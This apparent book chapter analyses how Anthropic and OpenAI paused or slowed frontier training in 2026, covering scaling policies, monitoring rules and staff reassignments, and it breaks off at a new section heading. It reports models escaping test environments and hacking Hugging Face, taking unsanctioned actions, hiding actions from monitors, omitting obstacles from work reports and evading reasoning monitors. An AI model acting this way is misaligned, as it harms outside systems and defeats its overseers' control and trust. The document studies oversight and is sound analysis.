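The founders gave up their influence inside OpenAI by leaving, as *Exit* predicts, but gained the authority to make decisions at their own company. A magazine profile shared on Readwise shows how that authority could change a dispute about timing. Anthropic's "frontier red team", which tests new models for dangerous abilities, was at a conference in Santa Cruz when it had to deal with an urgent problem before a release. The testers worked in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts while Amodei followed by video. They offered to go without sleep for 72 hours so that the company could keep to its schedule. The profile says most bosses would want to hear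 this, which suggests that Amodei cared less about the date than his testers did. Evaluators earn credit for finishing on time even when their chief executive would accept a delay.

### The promise of September 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied training and release to safeguards. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stricter protection against misuse and theft as models' abilities become more dangerous. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the scale "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if models became more dangerous faster than Anthropic could put the next level's protections in place.

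Anthropic made the promise before any dispute about a particular model. Nobody yet knew whose project a pause would hurt, so nobody had a reason to fight over that project. The promise also required a delay if a test result was bad enough and the safeguards were not ready, so a safety researcher would not have to persuade the chief executive to order one.

Somebody still had to judge whether a result was bad enough. Anthropic put a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of overseeing the policy. The first two were Sam McCandlish and, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan. Both were founders, and Kaplan was also the chief science officer, so enforcing a pause might have meant stopping his own research. A founder can stand up to other founders more easily than a junior evaluator can, but also shares their stake in the company's success.

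The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. On paper, this lets the Trust choose most of the people who supervise Amodei.

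It is much less clear that the Trust could stop a model's release. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that the Trust can technically override the company on safety, including by delaying a release. But he also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as saying the trustees have no authority over "day to day decisions". Both could be right if the Trust has to act through the directors it appoints, but that would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

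The founders can also get rid of the Trust if all seven of them agree and a majority of the shareholders who can vote support it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over holding a model back for a couple of months, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralize their control. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff shareholders might be able to defeat the trustees by voting.

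### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause.

| Question | Policy of September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards fall behind? | Anthropic pauses training of more powerful models | Anthropic adds safeguards and publishes its evaluations, with no automatic pause |
| Does it matter what rivals do? | Several commitments bind Anthropic whatever rivals do | Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead |
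| What about the strictest safeguards? | Anthropic promises some of them alone | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry |
| How does Anthropic plan ahead? | It defines the safeguards for each level | It publishes goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, lists three commitments that still apply whatever competitors do. Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For models capable of serious sabotage, it will describe what they can do and how it monitors them. For models that can automate AI research, it will pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. The first commitment could still delay a launch, since releasing a model without the required protections would break the policy. Anthropic could meet the second by explaining the risks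 and still go ahead with a launch.

The company's main reason was competition. As Semafor reported, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Ulysses stayed bound because he had ordered his crew not to untie him, but Anthropic's board could release the company from its promise whenever it liked.

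An example with invented numbers shows why such a promise is most likely to disappear before anyone needs it. Suppose there is a chance *p* that the promise will force a pause of *t* weeks, and each week would cost the company *k*. Rewriting the promise now would do *R* worth of damage to its reputation. The company gains by rewriting if

*p* × *t* × *k* > *R*.

With an even chance of a 12-week pause, a weekly loss of 2 and *R* = 8, the expected loss is 12. This is more than *R*, so the company rewrites the promise. If it had waited for an alarming test result, it would have lost 24 by pausing. Dropping the promise when the model was visibly dangerous might have done damage of 30, so the company would have kept its word. If rivals are further behind and the weekly loss is only 0.5, the expected loss is 3, which is less than *R*, and the company leaves the promise in place.

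This is another limit on the argument in *Consent*, besides the one in the India test. Microsoft avoided the joint safety board by not sending it a model, whereas a company with a written rule can change the rule in a quiet month. The example doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders reasoned this way, and their stated reason is serious. A pause that lets a less careful company take the lead could leave everyone worse off.

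Max Tegmark, a physicist and prominent critic of the industry, argues that AI companies helped create the competitive pressure they now cite by stalling regulation for years, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary promises law. This criticism is fairer to the industry as a whole than to Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, California's AI safety law, in 2025. Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with that law, and describes its scaling policy as voluntary.

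### The halts of summer 2026

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, in which outsiders test how well a model can break into computers. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error.

Models under test had been breaking into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that testers had deliberately switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards, and that in one case a misconfigured test environment gave a model access to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute separately recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 17 of the 19 actions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile but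 detailed article.

These halts fit *Shock*, since they followed incidents within weeks and covered the kinds of work that had gone wrong. But incidents can't explain everything Anthropic did that year. Fortune (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, three months before the halts. Anthropic also announced in April that it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

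The transfer took valuable engineering time from the product side. Axios adds that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old job. This rule was useful because a manager who wanted the engineers back had to show that the security work was finished, and could not just wait for a date to pass.

The halts did not affect most of Anthropic's business. Customers could still use Claude, and the company could still train models on lower-risk tasks. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer, so the halts put Anthropic at less of a competitive disadvantage than stopping alone would have.

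### What Amodei announced on 30 November

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel listing things Anthropic had already done. Newspapers disagreed about whether he had announced a delay in a model's release or in its training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was delaying a model's public release. The first paragraph of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delay in training, although the headline referred to the release.

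Amodei's essay shows that the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and longest stage of making a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts the relevant passage on the discussion site LessWrong. In it, Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He describes two other delays elsewhere in the essay, in sentences that Johnson quotes.

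| Stage | What Anthropic delayed | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining of the next model | January at the earliest, and later if safety and security progress is too slow |
| Internal use | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Amodei gives no date; Anthropic was testing it and strengthening its controls |
| Release | General release of new frontier models | When the classifiers that detect misuse are good enough |

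Anthropic therefore delayed all three things a company can pause, for different reasons and lengths of time. The release pause is the hardest to measure. Amodei says it pushed back some launches but doesn't name them. Anthropic had released two new models as recently as 9 November, one of which, Mythos 5.2, went only to vetted organizations.

Smaller-scale research continued during the training delay, so the chips and researchers did not have to stand idle. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time for their later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

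The staff changes may matter for longer than the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The engineers who moved in the spring had come from product teams and expected to go back. This time Anthropic was reassigning capability researchers, who had the most to gain from finishing the next model sooner. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

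Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

A short calculation shows how much such a wait slows things down. Suppose the new model would let researchers work *s* times as fast as they can with the old one. If they have to use the old one for the first *w* days of a project that lasts longer than that, they finish later by

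*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Wait | New model makes research 25% faster | New model doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days later | 7 days later |
| 60 days | 12 days later | 30 days later |
| 90 days | 18 days later | 45 days later |

Anthropic's own rule would therefore take up much less time than the six-week training delay. But the wait has a larger effect when the new model is a bigger improvement, which is when people most need time to study it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

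### Whether anybody had to be overruled

Anthropic has not said who first proposed the November delay, whether anyone opposed it, or how long a pause the safety staff wanted. Almost all public information about the decision comes from Amodei.

The public disagreement is mostly between Anthropic's leaders and people who think those leaders are not cautious enough. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in September, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some of them argued that Anthropic had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. The product side has said little in public. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei holds the same position, so her statement shows no disagreement between them.

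In November 2026 Amodei was paying attention and knew what he wanted. Kohl had found little bureaucratic politics under those conditions. Capability researchers who lost colleagues and weeks of work may have objected, but a chief executive can order a delay. The safety side may have got its way at Anthropic for the same reason it did at Google in 2020: the people at the top already agreed with it.

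Staff could still have influenced what Amodei wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. These recruits, some of them researchers a rival would gladly hire, might leave if Anthropic gave the practice up. At OpenAI in 2023, the threat to leave worked against directors who said they were protecting the mission. A similar threat at Anthropic could favour caution, although nobody has reported one behind the November delay.

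The same staff have a financial reason to worry about a long pause. According to NPR, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares when the company went public in November. That averages about $44 million each, though the shares are surely divided much less equally. A 1 percent fall in the share price would cost an employee with the average holding about $440,000 on paper.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer now formally signs off a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, and could refuse. Nobody has reported a refusal, so it is hard to say how much this step matters. Anthropic delayed pretraining before it started, so it did not have to abandon half-finished work.

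Amodei says no incident or suspected incident caused the delay. If he is right, *Shock* is not a simple explanation for it. But the company had just been through a summer of break-ins by its own models, which may have changed his view of the standard the next model should meet. OpenAI had also slowed down, as the LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley pointed out, which made it safer for Anthropic to do so. But Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November.

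### Who gains from the delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a public offering that raised a record $81 billion. Amodei published his essay eleven days later. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, although the company had announced that its next product would be late.

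*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, attributes part of the rise to the index company MSCI adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Nobody can say how much of the gain came from the essay, but investors do not seem to have seen the six-week delay as much of a loss.

Anthropic's prospectus makes it less likely that the company missed its schedule and renamed the result "heroic moral restraint", as one critic on X thought. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus, filed on 26 October before the listing, already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so even this critic believes that the company delayed something. The disclosure also means that the delay can't have been a response to events in November.

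But the prospectus cited better protection of the model's weights against theft as the reason for the delay, while the essay cites security and alignment. Protecting the weights makes catastrophes less likely and also protects the company's most valuable property, so an investor who cared nothing about safety might have supported the delay.

The delay also did not affect the products that were bringing in money. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models ten days before the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI, and that it would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from bringing in outside evaluators. On that reading, the November measures went further than the company had told investors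 to expect, but not far enough to threaten this year's revenue.

Critics have a stronger case about regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules only rich companies can afford would let the leaders "close the club" behind them. Amodei's proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which excludes most start-ups, but a company trying to catch up would face the same testing and waiting with less money. But the waiting period might hurt Anthropic more than most. METR, an independent group that measures AI capabilities, spent weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, which Amodei wants the law to slow.

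Anthropic privately asked for something weaker. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the full text came out, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the part about state law, and in the November essay Amodei opposed broad limits on what states could do. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, strongly agreed with him on that in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

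The draft is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic always wants the rules its chief executive describes in public. It is weaker evidence about the training delay, which slows the company whether or not Congress passes anything. Leaders can want a safer model, a better reputation and a law that suits them at the same time, and a six-week delay is short enough to serve all three aims.

A longer delay would be a harder test, since customers and investors would begin to notice it. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the pause if it isn't satisfied by January, but Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory, and outsiders never saw the original start date. The evaluators it has brought in, including METR, have access much like an employee's and might be able to check when the run begins, but they may not be free to publish what they find. When METR reported on its weeks inside the company,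 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

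## OpenAI, July to November 2026: training pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI had stopped training some of its best models twice before Anthropic announced its November delay. The first pause lasted two weeks and followed a July break-in by OpenAI's own models. The second began on 20 September and lasted eleven days. OpenAI also gave up a model it had planned to launch in October. Two years earlier, it had invited staff to a launch party before the safety tests began.

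OpenAI's safety staff had not risen in the hierarchy in the meantime and, if anything, had moved closer to the people whose work they might have to stop.

### Who the safety staff reported to

The Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, lost two leaders in less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 to become an intern on a team that applies AI to health care. OpenAI spread the preparedness work over several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governing it. The group's chair serves for one year, which leaves little time to build the reputation that Allison counted as part of a player's power.

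In 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving at the end of July. The memo announcing the merger said that demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence".

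aidatumpoint, a small newsletter that is critical of OpenAI, concluded that the new structure put safety further from decisions about release dates. But the same sentence in the memo could be a reason for the merger. If new models arrive more often, evaluators who hear about each one shortly before its launch will always be late. The merger did give Chen the authority to settle a quarrel between an evaluator and a capability researcher, and his own job is to produce better models.

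In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this report and then added OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

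The two sides agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether specialists who share a boss are still a team. In a dispute over a launch, it matters more whether anyone is responsible for assessing the risks together. Constantin thought no single team had an overview of all the risks any more. By OpenAI's account, Jain could have one, but if she reports to Glaese, as the newsletter's description implies, there are two research executives between her and Altman.

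### The break-in and what OpenAI stopped

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Safety researchers who wanted stricter controls had previously only been able to warn about what a model might do, but now the company had to explain a real incident.

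OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. The later decisions appear below in the order they became public.

| Decision | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August; many jobs still paused on 18 August | Some training and testing of GPT-6 Astra | Astra work that met the standard |
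| Reinforcement learning for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | This training for the latest models meant for release | Some other research; customer products |
| Largest planned training run | Until 28 August | That run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Wider halt | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Security tests of the research systems |
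| GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September | The planned October release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra; work on GPT-6.2 |

OpenAI made the first of these decisions after testing gave its evaluators preliminary evidence that Astra, the company's next flagship model, might meet the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold, and from then on work on the model had to meet the company's strictest security standard. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

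Jobs that missed the standard had to wait until engineers had moved them to safer systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first, so safety researchers could resume work before other teams. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total.

The evaluators had won time and better safeguards. OpenAI was unlikely to keep Astra from the public, since it had said from the start that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios thought the delay might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April for much the same reason, but had not announced a pause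 in that model's development.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) and said its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Altman wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety and alignment (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). He probably helped decide on the pause, but OpenAI's post names no one who ordered it or argued against it.

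Axios called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had said four days earlier that it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But Anthropic had halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July, so the contrast between the two companies was smaller than it looked.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It also judged the safeguards good enough for a launch, and released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

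The test result therefore complicated the launch without preventing it. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI could also argue that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it already sold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company ran tests that imitated the conditions of the July break-in, without the usual safeguards. Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. If customers would otherwise keep using Sol, delaying Astra longer also carries a safety risk. But Astra is better at hacking, so a rarer failure could do more damage, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it.

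### A training run that stops unless someone clears it

A training run normally continues until someone stops it, which favours product teams whenever the evidence is unclear. OpenAI partly reversed this default in August.

An automated system now monitors the models' behavior during training and evaluation. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

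An example with invented numbers shows what the change does. Suppose the system raises 100 alarms, 10 of them real, and staff can settle 70 percent of both the real and the false alarms within half an hour. If a run stops only when someone proves the danger, 3 real escapes continue past the deadline. If a run stops unless someone disproves the danger, those 3 stop, along with 27 harmless runs. The second rule is better if one escape does more harm than nine needless interruptions.

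A capability researcher could reasonably object to all 27. But under this rule he has to produce evidence about his own run within half an hour, whereas in most of the earlier disputes the safety staff had to persuade an executive to stop something. OpenAI doesn't say in its description whether a superior can overrule the teams, or which of them prevails if they disagree.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test favoured the system because the engineers already knew what that break-in looked like.

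### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Because the alert was automatic, nobody on the safety side had to notice the problem and decide whether to risk an argument by raising it.

OpenAI then extended the halt beyond that one run and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The 30-minute rule covers only the activity that set off the alarm, so someone senior presumably extended the halt to the other models. OpenAI also stopped using its frontier models internally. When the pause ended on 1 October, it resumed both internal use and reinforcement learning, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier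 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The September escape did far less damage than the one in July, yet the pause lasted almost as long. One reason is that OpenAI looked for further weaknesses while training was paused. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. Engineers fixed those flaws before training resumed, and OpenAI cut off internet access for models in training.

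OpenAI itself judged when the repairs were sufficient. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that they had found other weaknesses during an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

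On 18 November OpenAI set out the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal deployment and release. They include a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. It works on the servers that run the models, so research groups don't each have to build their own off switch. A pause is easier to enforce if the researchers who would lose by it don't have to carry it out.

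### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

While the September halt was still in force, news broke that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. Internal tests had found problems with the model's safety, alignment and respect for the limits of a task, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

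OpenAI had said in May 2025, after its problems with sycophancy, that behavioural faults like these could block a launch, and GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the first prominent case. In 2025, some testers felt that the GPT-4o update was off, but OpenAI released it because the user metrics were good. This time the people who doubted the model got a launch cancelled, although OpenAI has not said who they were or how many colleagues disagreed.

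They may have had allies on the product side. A company that lets an AI agent work on its accounts wants the agent to follow its instructions and report honestly what it did. A sales manager could therefore oppose this launch even if he didn't care about catastrophic risk. The tests that revealed Astra's hacking abilities gave him no similar reason to object, because some customers would pay for those abilities.

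OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been released in October, customers would have had a new Astra between 17 and 47 days sooner. OpenAI spent some of that time improving the product. According to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new version scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The company also kept selling a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

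OpenAI's competitors had also made progress that autumn. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and the old Astra about 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, which put OpenAI ahead of Google again but still behind Anthropic. Nobody has published a score for GPT-6.1, so it is unclear how much an October launch would have helped OpenAI keep up.

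The replacement was not clearly better on the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work." GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

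The launch of GPT-6.2 is hard to judge because one of OpenAI's two published reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 concerned how the model reported its work. The safety report compares GPT-6.2 with the September model, so GPT-6.2 could be much more honest than GPT-6.1 and still slightly worse than GPT-6. Alternatively, OpenAI may have become less willing to wait a second time, with two rivals ahead of it. A published pass mark for honest reporting would help to distinguish between these explanations.

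### Engineers and computing power

OpenAI lost research time to the pauses, and the repairs also took engineers away from products. Greg Brockman, the president, said the company had paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today. An anonymous source said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security in August (The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). The two figures may describe the same decision, but a quarter of the projects might not employ a quarter of the engineers.

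It also matters that Sottiaux gave the order, because he had recently taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems and could transfer the engineers himself. A head of security without authority over them would have had to ask the product side for them, in competition with every planned feature. Sottiaux could also take them back, and there is no report of exit criteria like those Anthropic set for the engineers it moved in the spring.

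The new monitoring also needs computing power, which OpenAI estimated in August at roughly 20 percent of the amount used by the model activity it watches. This is a different measure from the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI promised to superintelligence research in 2023. If the watched activity used a quarter of the company's chips, for example, monitoring would take 5 percent of the total. Monitoring is also security work, which may protect the company without teaching anyone how to control a smarter model.

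Such overhead gives capability researchers a new complaint. If a team has a fixed allocation of chips and must also run monitoring on it, every 120 chips do the work of 100, so its experiments take a fifth longer. The researchers then have a reason to want monitors that use less compute, and to argue that their own runs don't need monitoring.

### Why OpenAI stopped

The safety staff's arguments don't explain the timing, because they had been making the case for years. Employees had complained about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, five people told The Indian Express. They took their concerns to OpenAI's leaders and its board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. An OpenAI spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme working.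 Still, a quarter of the production engineers moved only after the break-in, as *Shock* predicts.

The safety staff did gain some power after the pauses, though in 2026 this power looks more like a result of the pauses than a cause of them. They can now help stop a run that nobody has been able to clear. OpenAI also wants safety cases for training, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a run is safe enough to proceed. If a large run needs one, its researchers depend on whoever can write a convincing case or find its flaws. In the terms of Hickson's theory, safety staff would then be resolving an uncertainty that holds up everyone else. But when OpenAI published guidelines in September, it called safety cases "an aspirational north star", and the guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models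 safer*.

The evidence that the leaders changed their minds is better. Brockman told reporters in September that "safety has to become our top priority", as Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports. Altman said it would be "very bad" if AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. OpenAI gave up nothing by making these statements, and Brockman made his at the launch of the model in question. The cancelled October launch and the paused projects are more persuasive because they required a sacrifice.

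The change had limits. The large training run restarted ten days after OpenAI announced that it was on hold, and Astra came out less than a week later. OpenAI's leaders seem to have moved towards a longer wait before going ahead, like the chief executive in the example of the 12-week delay, whose ideal went from 3 weeks to 6 because of an incident. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop if it can't sufficiently safeguard a system, but it decides when that point has come, and Anthropic withdrew a firmer promise in February.

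Leaders also acted on their own initiative. By the start of December, Chen had told researchers not to use the company's models on mathematics that could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to an internal message described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. OpenAI has not confirmed the report. If it is accurate, Chen restricted his own department even though his job as chief research officer gives him a stake in speed. Putting safety under him may therefore do less harm than critics feared while he is worried about such risks, but more if he stops worrying.

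Outside pressure is the hardest explanation to assess because it came from several directions. The clearest case of government pressure succeeding came before the break-in. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that in June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, but objected that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. In August a White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the Astra delay (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The president dismissed talk of danger to humanity as a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate that month, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), but one senator's threat was unlikely to become law quickly.

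OpenAI may have been trying to influence the rules before anyone imposed them. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI's policy staff called for changes to California's SB 53 that would require monitoring of frontier models during training. OpenAI was already paying for this monitoring, so the change would have put a similar burden on competitors. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms for their own safety rules (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). OpenAI representatives also said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing, and OpenAI would lose less by pausing first if it expected its rivals to slow down too.

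The planned stock market listing could have been a reason either to launch the model or to hold it back. Another break-in would frighten investors, but so would a long gap without a new flagship. OpenAI put the listing off until 2027, and by November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Bloomberg reports. Postponing the listing would have eased the pressure for an October launch if it came before the decision about the model, but the order of the two decisions is not public.

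No single explanation covers all the decisions. The summer pauses look like leaders reacting to a break-in they could not explain away. In September an alarm revealed the problem, and leaders would have looked foolish ignoring it because they had already promised in public to slow down when necessary. GPT-6.1 Astra had faults that both safety staff and business customers would mind, so its cancellation is the weakest evidence of who has power over whom.

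By late November, people inside OpenAI were now arguing about models the company had not announced. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. Two days later Axios reported, from interviews with more than two dozen people, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies or to stop training more advanced ones. Exame (2026), which summarized the report, noted that neither company had announced a general halt.

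The two options under debate, keeping a model internal and stopping the training of its successors, would hurt different people. The first would deprive the product side of its next launch but let researchers use the model without sharing it with competitors. The second would take that advantage away from the researchers, so capability researchers who support the first as a safety measure may oppose the second. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks.

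## OpenAI and Anthropic staff, July to November 2026: a petition, dismissals and resignations

Executives announced the pauses of 2026, and many of their employees also wanted AI development to slow down. Between July and November, more than a thousand people at AI companies signed a petition, a few resigned publicly, and others told reporters about their concerns. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute the company's reasons.

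### A petition addressed to the government

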